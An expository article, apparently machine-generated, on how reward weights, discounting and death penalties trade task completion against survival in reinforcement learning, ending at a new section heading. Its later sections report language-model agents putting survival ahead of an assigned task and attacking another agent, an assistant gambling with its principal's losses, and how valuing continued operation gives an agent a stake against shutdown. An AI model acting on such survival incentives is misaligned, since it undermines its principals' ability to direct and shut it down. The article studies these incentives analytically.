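# How reward weights trade off completing a task against staying alive in multi-objective reinforcement learning

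## Rewards, weights and what survival means for a learning agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, to make a series of decisions. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a driving simulator, and receives a number, called a reward, after each action. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. The designer who writes the rule for assigning rewards also determines how much danger the agent will accept, even if unintentionally. An agent that earns a lot for reaching a goal and loses little if it is destroyed on the way has reason to take risks that an agent with different rewards would avoid. When the rewards come from several objectives, such as finishing a mission, defeating opponents and staying intact, the way the agent trades these off depends on the relative sizes, or weights, of the rewards.

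The standard model divides time into steps. At each step, the environment is in some state (in a game, the positions and health of all the characters) and the agent takes an action, which leads to a new state and a reward. The agent's policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. In an episodic task, the sequence of steps stops when the environment enters a terminal state, after which a new episode can start (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

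The return is the sum of the rewards that the agent collects in an episode, usually discounted, and the aim of training is to maximise its expected value. Discounting multiplies each reward by a factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once per step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Murphy calculates that, with a discount factor γ of 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when an episode could run forever, but 1 − γ can also be interpreted as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step. An agent with γ = 0.95 would then last about 20 steps on average, or two seconds if each step takes a tenth of a second. Discounting therefore affects the agent's choices in the same way as a constant risk of death that no action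 can reduce.

### What an agent loses by dying

Death here means any failure that ends the agent's episode or its chance of further reward, such as being killed in a game or crashing a car. In the formal model, death is a terminal state, which Murphy defines as a state that leads only back to itself, with a reward of 0 each time. Death can therefore lower the agent's return even if the designer attaches no penalty to it, because the agent loses whatever reward it would have collected later. This loss is the continuation value, V, the return the agent can still expect if it stays alive.

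ViZDoom is a research platform built on the video game Doom, and its documentation, *Default scenarios/environments*, describes a scenario called "Take Cover" that isolates this effect. Monsters throw fireballs at a player who can only move left and right. The agent receives +1 for every tic (the game's unit of time) it stays alive, and there is no penalty for death. Dodging is still the right policy, because every hit brings death closer and the agent stops earning points once the episode ends.

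"Health Gathering" has the same +1 per tic but adds a penalty of 100 for dying. The player stands on an acid floor and needs to find medical kits. Without discounting, an agent that dies when it would have lasted another 1,000 tics loses 1,000 points of future reward and 100 more to the penalty, so the penalty is a small part of the loss. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and one step per tic, even an endless stream of +1s is worth only 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, the same as the penalty.

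In "Defend the Center", the agent receives +1 for each monster killed and −1 for dying. According to the documentation, death is inevitable because ammunition is limited. Every policy therefore eventually receives the −1, and a careful policy differs from a careless one in how many monsters it kills first.

### Several objectives, one number

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines a multi-objective problem as a standard one in which each action yields a vector of rewards, with one entry per objective, instead of a single number. In MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a standard test environment, the spacecraft's reward vector has four entries: +100 for a successful landing or −100 for a crash, a shaping reward (extra guidance meant to speed up learning), and separate penalties for the fuel used by the main engine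 and the side engines.

The value of a policy is then a vector too, and vectors do not always have an order. If one policy lands more often and another burns less fuel, neither is better until someone decides how much fuel a landing is worth. The usual way to decide is a weighted sum, which multiplies each objective's reward by a fixed weight and adds the results:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_d r_d

Once the weights are fixed, a multi-objective problem can always be rewritten as an ordinary problem with a single reward function, as *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) notes. Conversely, any reward function that gives +100 for one event and −5 for another is already a weighted sum of objectives, even if its designer never used the term. Some tasks have many objectives. For self-driving cars, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues,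 2021) names progress to the destination, travel time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, vehicle wear and the passengers' experience, among others, all of which the designer has to combine into one number.

A weight sets how much one objective counts relative to the others, but it does not directly determine the outcome. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a power producer that wants to double its average output. Doubling the weight on output may not achieve this, because the relation between weights and results may well be non-linear. Some preferences also cannot be expressed by any weighted sum.

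### The arena agent

An invented example puts the terms together. An agent enters an arena full of armed opponents with a mission, say to carry a package to the far exit. The episode ends when the agent delivers the package, dies or runs out of time. Its reward has four terms:

- **M**, the mission reward, which the agent receives once, on delivery.
- **K**, the kill reward, for each opponent defeated. This is an intermediate reward, meaning a reward for an event on the way to the goal.
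- **D**, the terminal penalty, a negative reward given once, when the agent dies. D stands for its size, so the agent receives −D.
- **c**, the per-step reward, a constant for every step of the episode. A positive c is a survival bonus and a negative c is a time penalty.

Without discounting, the return of an episode with n kills and T steps is nK + cT, plus M if the agent delivers the package, minus D if it dies.

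Designers of real environments choose very different values for such terms, even within one game. In ViZDoom's "Deadly Corridor", the agent earns points for getting closer to a vest at the far end and loses 100 points for dying. "My Way Home", a maze without enemies, gives +1 for reaching the vest and −0.0001 per tic. EnvPool, a library for running training environments, gives +1 for a kill and −0.75 for a death in Doom by default, with much smaller amounts for hits, health, armour and ammunition.

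Depending on the weights, the arena agent may end up behaving in quite different ways. It may fight recklessly, attacking everyone in reach and usually dying before it gets to the exit. It may hide in a corner until time runs out, which keeps it alive and accomplishes nothing. Or it may head for the exit, fight when an opponent blocks the way, and accept a moderate risk of being killed. Suppose that these three policies have the following averages:

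- The fighter makes 3 kills, delivers the package in 40% of episodes, dies in the other 60%, and lasts 100 steps.
- The courier makes 1 kill, delivers in 80%, dies in 20%, and lasts 200 steps.
- The hider makes no kills, never delivers, dies in 2%, and lasts 500 steps.

Their expected returns, without discounting, are:

| Weights | Fighter | Courier | Hider |
|---|---|---|---|
| M = 100, K = 10, D = 50, c = 0 | 40 | **80** | −1 |
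| The same, but K = 50 | **160** | 120 | −1 |
| The same as the first row, but D = 1,000 | −530 | −110 | **−20** |
| The same as the first row, but c = 1 | 140 | 280 | **499** |

The policies are identical in every row. Only the prices differ, and each of the three policies comes out on top somewhere.

Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number, by contrast, does not change how the policies rank. If every reward is multiplied by k, the return G of each episode becomes kG, so the expected return of each policy is also multiplied by k. With k = 10, the first row becomes 400, 800 and −10, in the same order as before. A reward of 10 for a kill and a penalty of 50 for death therefore describe the same preferences as 1 and 5, provided that M and c are scaled down by the same factor. The terminal penalty D must be scaled too, since doubling only M, K and c has the same effect as halving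 D. Adding a constant to the reward at every step is different, as the last row shows, because a long episode includes the constant more times than a short one.

In *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment*, Fanti (2023) trained agents in an arena similar to this one. Two agents with short-range weapons shared a room with healing items and a shrinking safe zone, and they took damage whenever they were outside the zone. In the most competitive version, an agent received +1 for each step alive, −1 for each step dead, +100 for each kill and −100 for dying. Kills per episode were still close to 0 after 10 million steps of training, even though the reward for a kill equaled that for a hundred steps of survival.

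Fanti's explanation is that the episode stopped as soon as only one agent was left, so an early kill also ended the winner's own reward of +1 per step. Staying out of combat could therefore bring in far more than the kill reward. Two of the other versions, neither of which rewarded killing, support this. Agents almost always attacked an opponent within range when the episode ran until both agents were dead, but learned to hold back when the first death ended it. The four numbers alone would not have revealed this, because an event's effect on total reward includes any future reward it cuts off.

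### Intended, optimal and learned behaviour

In the most competitive version, Fanti's agents also often wandered outside the safe zone and ignored healing items in plain view, although both habits shortened their lives and reduced their reward. This happened because training had not found a good policy for the reward as written, not because of the weights.

What the designer wants, the policy that is optimal for the written reward, and the policy that training finds are distinct but easy to confuse. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) uses terms it credits to Ortega and Maini to distinguish the ideal specification, which is what the designer intended, from the design specification, which is what the designer implemented (here, the written reward). A summary of DeepMind's safety research in Analytics India Magazine adds a "revealed" specification, which is the behaviour of the finished system.

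The distinction matters if the designer of the arena agent wants deliveries but gets an agent that hides. If D is 1,000, the fault is in the weights, because hiding beats both alternatives in the table and further training will at best produce a more skilful hider. If D is 50, hiding earns −1 and the courier earns 80, so the weights already favour delivery and the fault is in training. Perhaps the agent died so often in its early attempts that it never reached the exit and never received M. Lowering D might still help in that case, but it would change the task to fix a learning problem.

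An agent can also become too cautious when its reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a grid world in which an agent gains 1 for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster hits it. Shields earn no reward, but they protect the agent and destroy any monster that runs into it. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once they are gone. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present, and then tested it on 200-step episodes. It kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and ended up with fewer apples than an agent trained on the 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes was enough to remove the problem, with no change to the rewards. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a similar failure in a game where, during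 training, a coin always lay at the end of the level. In new situations, the agent could still get through levels skilfully but did not pursue the coin.

Researchers disagree about which of these gaps should count against a reward function. *RDA* (2026) judges a reward by the policy that training produces. In its notation, a learning algorithm L uses an environment E and a reward function R to produce a policy L(E, R), and a score S measures how well that policy fits the designer's instruction I. The best reward function maximises S(L(E, R), I). This expression doesn't include the optimal policy for R, so two rewards with the same optimal policy can get different scores, and changing the learning algorithm can change which reward is best.

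Knox and colleagues prefer to examine a reward function independently of any algorithm. They treat it as a warning sign when designers tune rewards until the trained agents perform better, because such tuning has unexamined consequences. Their caution seems well placed for an agent that can die. Weights may look safe only because the current algorithm is too weak to find a reckless policy that earns the most reward under them, and a better algorithm would find it.

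## How much risk of death an agent will accept for a reward

The arena agent's choice between fighting and heading for the exit consists of many smaller decisions, such as whether to attack an opponent within reach or hold back. Suppose an agent that attacks kills the opponent with probability 1 − q and dies with probability q. The reward for a kill is K, the penalty for death is D, and an agent that survives the step has continuation value V from the next step on, whichever option it chose.

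Holding back is then worth γV. Attacking is worth (1 − q)(K + γV) − qD, so it is the better choice when

(1 − q)(K + γV) − qD > γV.

Subtracting γV from both sides and collecting the terms in q leaves K > q(K + D + γV), or

**q < K / (K + D + γV).**

The right-hand side is the break-even risk, the probability of death at which the agent is indifferent between attacking and holding back. Its denominator adds up everything that separates a successful attack from a fatal one: the kill reward the agent misses, the penalty it pays and the future it loses. With K = 1, the formula gives:

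| Future at stake (γV) | Terminal penalty (D) | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 11.1% |
| 8 | 1 | 10% |
| 8 | 10 | 5.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |

An agent that expects future rewards worth eight kills if it survives will refuse any attack with more than an 11.1% chance of death, even with no penalty for dying. Adding a penalty equal to the kill reward (D = 1) only lowers this threshold to 10%, and halving it from 11.1% requires a penalty nine times the kill reward (D = 9). With D = 1 and no future rewards to lose, the agent attacks at any risk below 50%. The future rewards at stake often affect the threshold more than the penalty does, but the designer doesn't set their value directly. It depends on the other rewards within reach, the discount factor and the agent's skill. An agent that still plays badly expects little future reward, so it has reason to accept more risk under the same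 weights.

Raising K may also increase the accepted risk less than expected, because if all of the agent's future reward comes from kills, doubling K doubles V. With D = 0, the break-even risk is then 2/(2 + 16), which is still 11.1%. A higher kill reward makes this agent accept more risk only by making the penalty D smaller relative to K and V.

If an attack succeeds with probability p, kills the agent with probability q and otherwise changes nothing, the condition for attacking becomes pK > q(D + γV). With K = 1, γV = 8 and no death penalty, an attack with a 30% chance of success and a 5% chance of death is not worth making, because the expected gain is 0.3 and the expected loss is 0.4. Knox and colleagues did this kind of calculation in reverse on published driving rewards, to find the crash rate an agent would accept under each one.

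### The future as an unwritten penalty

Many Atari games give the player several lives. A common training trick treats each lost life as the end of the episode, although the game continues. The trick leaves the rewards unchanged but sets the value of everything after the lost life to 0. This makes the agent risk averse, as *Observe and Look Further* (2018) points out. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) compared agents trained with and without the trick, and in Breakout the scores of those trained with it rose much faster. The paper's explanation is that almost all Atari games give only positive rewards, so the trick in effect trains the agent to avoid losing a life "at all costs". That overstates the effect, because an agent that loses a life gives up only γV, the discounted value of continuing to play, and a large enough reward would still outweigh that loss.

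γV is also the wrong penalty when a player has lives to spare. Losing the first of five lives leaves four, so the true loss is the difference in value between playing on with five lives and with four. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning research, has the option to treat a lost life as the end of the episode, but leaves it off by default. The option helps in some of the simpler games but hurts in others, because the agent can't learn how much future reward it really loses with each life. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) tested its own agent with and without the option and concluded that the two sets of scores are not comparable.

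The break-even formula covers these cases if γV becomes γ(V − V₀), where V₀ is the value of the agent's position after dying. If carrying on is worth 8 and restarting is worth 6, an agent with K = 1 and no penalty accepts a risk of up to 33%, instead of 11.1%.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) removed the death signal. Its agents earned reward only for reaching situations they could not yet predict well, and their returns continued past the end of each game. Death was then "just another transition", to be avoided only if it was boring. The agents avoided it because dying sent them back to the start of the game, which they had already seen many times.

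Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, deliberately used the loss of future reward to train a four-legged robot, Solo-12, to climb stairs and obstacles without exceeding limits such as those on joint torque. Whenever the simulated robot broke a limit, the algorithm multiplied its reward from that step on by 1 − δ instead of imposing a penalty. Here δ is a probability of termination that grows with the size of the violation. On flat ground in simulation, the robot earned an average reward of 682.9 and exceeded a torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 593.2 and 8% for a penalty-based method.

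Agents earned no reward when any violation, however small, cut off all future reward. Chane-Sane and colleagues explain that an agent can't learn to recover from a violation if the first one always ends the episode. The comparison used four training runs per method, but the gap was wide. Their method also requires rewards that are never negative, because an agent expecting negative future rewards would benefit from a violation that cut them off.

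Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) analyse what such a scheme optimises in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. In their model, each state and action has a probability α of continuing, which multiplies both the current reward and the discount factor γ. They prove that adding a constant κ to the reward at every step adds exactly κ times the probability of survival to the agent's objective, once the objective is scaled by 1 − γ. Survival here means that the process is still running at a random moment, whose distribution depends on γ. A designer who adds a constant is therefore setting the weight on survival, though in a different unit from the terminal penalty.

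An agent's reward can also depend on survival alone. Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, gave an agent a reward at each step equal to the logarithm of its probability of surviving that step. The reward is about −0.005 for a step with a 0.5% risk of death and about −0.041 for a step with a 4% risk. Because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, the rewards along any course of events sum to the logarithm of the probability of surviving all of it. This agent gets no reward for kills, so K is 0 in the break-even formula and the agent will accept no risk of death for a kill.

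### The same risk, step after step

The break-even formula takes V as given, but V itself depends on the risks the agent will take later. To compare whole ways of life, suppose that at every step the agent makes a kill with probability k and dies with probability q, and that this never changes. With K = 1, each step brings k − qD on average, and the agent is alive to continue with probability 1 − q. The value of the policy, v, therefore satisfies

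v = k − qD + γ(1 − q)v,

which gives

**v = (k − qD) / (1 − γ(1 − q)).**

For example, a cautious policy might have k = 0.05 and q = 0.005, and an aggressive one k = 0.2 and q = 0.04. Per step, the aggressive agent kills four times as often but is eight times as likely to die. It lives for 25 steps on average, compared with 200 for the cautious agent.

| Discount factor (γ) | Cautious, D = 0 | Aggressive, D = 0 | Penalty above which caution is better |
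|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 1.47 | about 4.0 |
| 0.99 | 3.34 | 4.03 | about 1.5 |
| 0.999 | 8.34 | 4.88 | none needed |

The pattern comes from the denominator of the formula, where γ(1 − q) acts as a single discount factor that combines discounting with the agent's own risk of death. At γ = 0.9, discounting alone acts like a 10% risk of death at every step. Lowering the agent's own risk from 4% to 0.5% reduces the combined rate from 13.6% to about 10.5%, so caution gains the agent very little. At γ = 0.999, the same change reduces the combined rate from 4.1% to 0.6%, which makes the effective horizon almost seven times as long. Without a penalty, the two policies are equally good at γ ≈ 0.993.

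Researchers often choose the discount factor for technical reasons, such as stable training. *Observe and Look Further* used 0.999, where most work on Atari used 0.99, because its algorithm could handle the longer horizon. In the example above, raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 replaces the aggressive policy with the cautious one, without any change to the rewards.

Discounting can represent endings the agent doesn't control, such as engine failure or a person shutting down a robot. However, *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) notes that discounting may misrepresent risks that depend on what the agent does. The arena agent therefore needs both γ and q.

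The designer may also not know how dangerous the world is. In Pathworld, a test environment from *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019), the agent picks one of several paths to follow to the end. Longer paths lead to larger rewards, but the agent can die at every step, and the danger varies between trials and can't be observed. If the danger λ were always 0.05, the chance of surviving 100 steps would be e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. If λ instead follows an exponential distribution with an average of 0.05, the chance is 1/(1 + 0.05 × 100), or 16.7%, because the agent mostly survives long paths in the trials that happen to be safe. An agent that discounted rewards by this hyperbolic curve, which falls more slowly, coped with the danger even though it had never died in training.

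### When every policy ends in death

As γ approaches 1, the terminal penalty loses its influence. Suppose that there is no discounting and no time limit, and that every policy eventually dies with probability 1. Let X be the sum of all the other rewards in an episode, and assume that its expected value is finite. Death happens exactly once, so the return is X − D in every episode, and a policy's expected return is E[X] − D. For any two policies A and B, the difference is

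(E[X_A] − D) − (E[X_B] − D) = E[X_A] − E[X_B].

The penalty D drops out of the comparison, so its size cannot change the ranking. In the example, the cautious policy makes 0.05/0.005 = 10 kills in an average life and the aggressive one makes 5. Their values are 10 − D and 5 − D, so the cautious policy is better by 5. If the aggressive policy made more kills per life, no penalty could reverse that ranking either. ViZDoom's "Defend the Center" comes close to this case.

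Discounting gives the penalty some influence because a late death then reduces the return less than an early one. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1 lowers the cautious agent's discounted return by 0.33 on average and the aggressive agent's by 0.81.

A time limit has a similar effect, because some agents are still alive when the episode stops and never pay the penalty. With a limit of N steps and no discounting, the chance of dying before the end is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ, and the value of a policy is

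(k/q − D) × (1 − (1 − q)ᴺ).

With N = 100, the cautious agent makes 3.9 kills and dies in 39% of episodes, while the aggressive agent makes 4.9 kills and dies in 98%. The aggressive agent scores higher until the death penalty D exceeds about 1.7. With N = 1,000, nearly all cautious agents also die before the limit, so even a penalty of 100 widens the gap between the policies by less than one point.

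A time limit also changes what the agent should do near the end, because V is small when few steps are left and the break-even risk rises. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a driving task. A car is in a queue, nine places from an exit that gives a reward of 1. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car forward. Overtaking has an 80% chance of moving it forward but a 10% chance of causing a collision, which ends the episode.

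When the car is one place from the exit with one move left, it should overtake, because overtaking succeeds 80% of the time and staying in the queue succeeds 50%. With two moves left, it should stay in the queue first and overtake only if that fails. This plan succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, compared with 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 for overtaking at once and trying again if the car neither advances nor crashes. One extra move is therefore enough to make overtaking at once too risky, even though there is no penalty for collisions.

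Agents can learn this only if their inputs include how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues found that agents with this input adapted their overtaking to the remaining time, whereas agents without it settled on various fixed mixtures of safe and dangerous moves. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward, a time-aware agent learned a "photo finish", as the researchers call it, throwing itself forward and falling just before the end, when a fall would no longer lose it any future reward.

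That is a good policy only if the time limit is part of the task. If the limit is used only for convenience in training, Pardo and colleagues recommend adding the estimated value of the last state to the return, as though the episode had continued. A Hopper agent trained this way on 200-step episodes learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps. This correction also removes any influence the terminal penalty had gained from the time limit, because the agent again plans as if the episode had no fixed end.

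### Agents with a budget to stay alive

So far, the rewards and the risk of death have been separate, but in many settings the agent dies when its rewards run out. A trading firm goes bankrupt after enough losses, and an animal starves after enough failed hunts. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022) studied a simple version, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and must stop if its budget reaches zero. In its simulations with a small budget, one algorithm rarely ran out of budget but did worse than the others because it explored too little to find the best options.

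Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, extended this into a theory of when agents seek or avoid risk. Each reward R is added to a budget b, and when b reaches zero the agent stops and collects nothing more. The budget can't become negative, so the agent only ever experiences a clipped reward:

R̃ = max(−b, R).

An agent with a budget of 10 that suffers a loss of 100 loses only 10. The researchers call this limited liability, after the rule that shareholders of a bankrupt company don't owe its debts. The value of a policy is the expected immediate reward, with losses clipped at the budget, plus the expected value of the future, which counts only if the agent survives. Limited liability encourages an agent to gamble, while the prospect of a future makes it more cautious, even though its only instruction is to maximise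 expected reward.

Their labels for the resulting behaviour differ from the usual ones in economics, which describe the shape of a utility function. A risk-neutral agent picks the action with the highest expected reward. An agent with survival preferences picks the action most likely to keep it alive. A risk-seeking agent compares actions only by their good outcomes, weighted by probability.

An agent with a large enough budget is risk-neutral. A budget that covers the worst possible loss at every remaining step is always sufficient, so the amount needed falls as the end approaches. An agent with a small budget and many steps left tends to choose the safest action. In Jarne Ornia and colleagues' theorem, this is certain to happen if the safe action raises the chance of surviving the next step by at least

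(ε + v_max − v_min) / v_max,

where ε is the immediate reward that safety gives up, and v_max and v_min are the highest and lowest future values over the possible budgets. If the future is worth the same V at every budget, the condition shrinks to ε/V. Put in the arena agent's attack, for which ε = (1 − q)K − qD and holding back improves survival by q, and it becomes the break-even formula with γ = 1. The theorem extends the same trade-off to futures that depend on how much the agent has left.

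A small budget with few steps left has the opposite effect and makes the agent risk-seeking. The researchers illustrate this with two coins. The safe coin always pays $1, and the risky one pays $10 or loses $10 with equal probability, so its expected payoff is zero. An agent with $1 and one round left can lose only that dollar, so the risky coin gives it an expected final budget of $5.50, compared with $2 for the safe coin. With three rounds left, starting with the risky coin is still slightly better, at $6.88 against $6.50. With ten rounds left, it is better to start with the safe coin, because ten safe flips guarantee a final $11 and the agent would lose all of that if it gambled and lost.

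The paper's main experiments train no agents and instead calculate optimal policies exactly by working backwards from the last step. In the two-coin game and two other problems, one of them a random set of ten actions, the agents' calculated reward exceeded that of the best risk-neutral action when budgets were small and horizons short, because the agents did not have to cover their losses. In the two problems where the safest action did not also have the highest average reward, longer horizons made agents with small budgets give up reward to stay alive. Both effects faded as budgets grew. The calculations assume a single resource and an agent that knows all the probabilities, so they show what the incentives are but not whether a learning agent would discover them.

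Biology has a related idea in the asset-protection principle, which *Body mass and sex, but not breeding condition and season, influence open‐field exploration in the yellow‐necked mouse* credits to Clark. It predicts that animals with more expected future reproduction should take fewer risks, since they have more to lose. Expected future reproduction corresponds to V. According to *Life stage shapes condition-dependent foraging under predation risk in an electric fish*, the principle also implies that animals in poor condition should accept more danger from predators to get food. The poor agents above are cautious instead, but they always have a safe way to rebuild their budget. A starving animal may not have one, in which case hiding does little to protect its future reproduction.

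### When the agent's losses are not the principal's

The budget model matters most when an agent acts for someone else, whom Jarne Ornia and colleagues call the principal. The agent's losses stop at its budget, but the principal may have to bear the rest. In their example, an AI assistant starts with a user satisfaction of 10 and loses the user if it falls to zero. The assistant can ask for more detail, which always earns 1. A moderate answer earns 10 with 90% probability and loses 20 otherwise, for an average of 7. A very detailed answer earns 10 with 95% probability and loses 100 otherwise, for an average of 4.5.

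The principal would choose the moderate answer. But if only one exchange remains, the assistant can't lose more than 10. The moderate answer is then worth 8 to it and the detailed one 9, so it picks the detailed answer, which could do the most damage. Raising the loss from 100 to 1,000 wouldn't change its choice, because the assistant would still lose only 10.

From this, the researchers conclude that penalising bad outcomes is ineffective under limited resources. The designer has to reward an alternative that can't lead to the bad outcome, and such an alternative may not exist. This conclusion depends on the penalty being part of the budget. The arena agent loses the full D whatever it has earned, so a larger penalty lowers its break-even risk. The warning applies to tasks in which the score and the means of survival are the same quantity, such as managing a trading account.

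The agent may also plan over a shorter period than the principal cares about, perhaps because longer plans take too much computation. It then risks death near the end of its own horizon, even though the principal still cares about what happens afterwards. Lengthening the horizon helps, but the number of extra steps needed is roughly proportional to the value at stake divided by the safer action's advantage in survival. If the safer action is only slightly safer, the horizon has to be much longer.

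Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave the two-coin game to five language models. With ten rounds, all five chose the safe coin. With three rounds and permission to think at length, the three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the risky coin, and the two models without extended reasoning chose the safe one. When told to answer quickly, the reasoning models switched to the safe coin. The researchers present this as an illustration, not a statistical result.

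They interpret this to mean that more reasoning lets a model discover its limited liability. However, the prompt is ambiguous. The game stops when the money runs out, but the prompt doesn't specify who covers the rest of a $10 loss. GPT-4o treated a loss as leaving a balance of −$9. Under that interpretation, the safe coin is correct, because starting with the risky one leads to an average of $2, while three safe flips lead to $4. Some of the difference between the models may therefore come from how they interpreted the rules.

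Language models can also put survival ahead of a task when no reward function includes either. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) told simulated agents to fetch a treasure. Seven of the eight models complied every time when the path was safe. When the path crossed lethal poison, compliance fell to 33% in four of the eight, including GPT-4o, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time. All the percentages are multiples of a sixth, which suggests very few trials. In a separate test, in which two agents were running out of energy, GPT-4o attacked the other agent 83% of the time, but only 17% of the time when the situation was described as a game. A preference that shifts this much with the wording is hard to treat as a fixed value for V.

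A high continuation value makes an agent careful, but it also has a drawback for the principal, because it gives the agent more to lose from any ending, including a deliberate shutdown. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which proposes a system of incentives for long-lived personal AI agents, acknowledges that any mechanism that makes continued operation valuable to an agent has this effect. Part of its answer is to let the principal reset the agent's accumulated standing at any time, without negotiating with the agent. A reset reduces what the agent would lose by being shut down, but by the break-even formula it also reduces what the agent would lose by taking a fatal risk.

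## Why rewards paid every step can make agents prolong or end their episodes

In the break-even formula, an agent that dies gives up its discounted future return, γV, which is a loss only if V is positive. An agent that receives a time penalty at every step may expect a negative return from staying alive, and dying then avoids the remaining penalties. If D + γV is below zero, the condition K > q(K + D + γV) holds for every q, so the arena agent would attack even if the attack were certain to kill it.

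The incentive arises because most code treats everything after death as worth zero. Many algorithms learn by moving their estimate of an action's value towards a target, which Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, write as

y = r + γ · I · Q(s′).

Here r is the reward just received, Q(s′) is the estimated value of the next state, and I is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it has ended. When the agent dies, I sets the future value in the target to zero. The designer never chose this zero and it doesn't appear in the reward function, but it makes death better than any negative future and worse than any positive one.

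### Time penalties and survival bonuses

Designers use time penalties to make agents hurry. Suppose the arena agent pays 0.1 per step (c = −0.1), receives 10 for delivering the package and has a discount factor of 0.99. If it needs N steps to deliver, its return is

−0.1(1 + γ + … + γᴺ⁻¹) + 10γᴺ = −10(1 − γᴺ) + 10γᴺ = 20γᴺ − 10.

| Steps to the exit | Return |
|---|---|
| 10 | 8.1 |
| 50 | 2.1 |
| 69 | 0.0 |
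| 100 | −2.7 |
| 200 | −7.3 |
| Never arrives | −10 |

For an agent 100 steps from the exit, the discounted time penalties total 6.3 and the discounted delivery reward is 3.7, for a return of −2.7. Dying at once returns −D, where D is the terminal penalty, so the agent prefers to die immediately unless D exceeds 2.7. With no terminal penalty, it would walk to the exit from 50 steps away, but from 100 steps away it would walk into the nearest enemy's fire.

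An agent that never finds the exit has an expected return of −10, so D has to exceed 10 to make staying alive better than dying. Every agent starts training in roughly this position. With D set to 5, a competent agent 100 steps from the exit does better by staying alive, but an untrained agent may learn to die quickly and never discover the reward for exiting. General bounds on D therefore have to allow for incompetent agents as well as skilled ones.

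Discounting can make an agent hurry without giving it a reason to die. If c is 0, delivery is worth 10γᴺ, which falls by 1% with each step of delay but stays positive, so even a late delivery is worth more than dying. *ProCredit* (2026) calls the same pressure on language-model agents a "length tax", because an extra turn that changes nothing still delays every later reward. In its training runs, discounting shortened the agents' trajectories at all three levels of task difficulty.

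A survival bonus creates the opposite problem. With c = +0.1 and γ = 0.99, staying alive forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, exactly as much as delivering the package. If the delivery reward M were 9, an agent standing at the exit would never step through it. When delivery ends the episode, it beats waiting forever only if

M > c / (1 − γ).

Increasing γ to 0.999 raises this threshold from 10 to 100. The hider in the arena table did so well at c = 1 for the same reason.

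### What an ideal agent would do

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved how the sign of rewards affects AIXI, an idealized mathematical agent that can learn any computable environment but that no computer could run. AIXI assigns probabilities to what it might perceive next, and these can add up to less than 1. The researchers interpret the shortfall as the probability of death, after which the agent perceives nothing and takes no more actions. They prove that AIXI values death defined this way the same as an ordinary terminal state with a reward of 0.

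Two of their theorems concern a version of the agent that knows its true environment and always has at least one action whose value isn't zero:

- If rewards are bounded and never negative, the agent will not take an action that leads to certain, immediate death.
- If rewards are bounded and always negative, the agent will take such an action whenever one is available.

The proofs use the fact that certain death has a value of 0. When no reward is negative, an action with a non-zero value must be worth more than 0, so it is better than certain death. When all rewards are negative, every action that might keep the agent alive is worth less than 0, so certain death is better. The theorems don't cover actions that only risk death, or rewards of mixed sign like those in the table above, where the better choice depends on how far away the goal is.

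If an agent lives forever, subtracting 1 from every reward does not change how its policies rank, because every policy's return falls by the same 1/(1 − γ). But if the agent can die, the reward for being dead stays at 0 while the other rewards shift from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0, so being dead goes from giving the lowest possible reward to giving the highest.

To preserve the agent's original preferences, the designer would also have to subtract 1 from the reward at each step after death. At γ = 0.99, this is equivalent to a terminal penalty of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. By the same calculation, with a time penalty of 0.1 per step, death is exactly as bad as wandering forever when the death penalty D is 10.

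Martin and colleagues suggest that the range of rewards could serve as a safety device. An agent that receives only negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, ideally before it became dangerous. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a hazard and that giving it a relatively safe way to self-destruct is a significant design problem.

They also show that AIXI, which has to learn about its environment within a single life, becomes overconfident. Each time it survives a danger, it lowers its estimate of the risk, because only its own death could prove that the danger was real. On the path it actually follows, the estimate tends to zero, whatever the true risk. It may still predict that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would be fatal. Ordinary training avoids this problem by running many episodes, so the algorithm can learn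 from each death.

### Standing still and falling over

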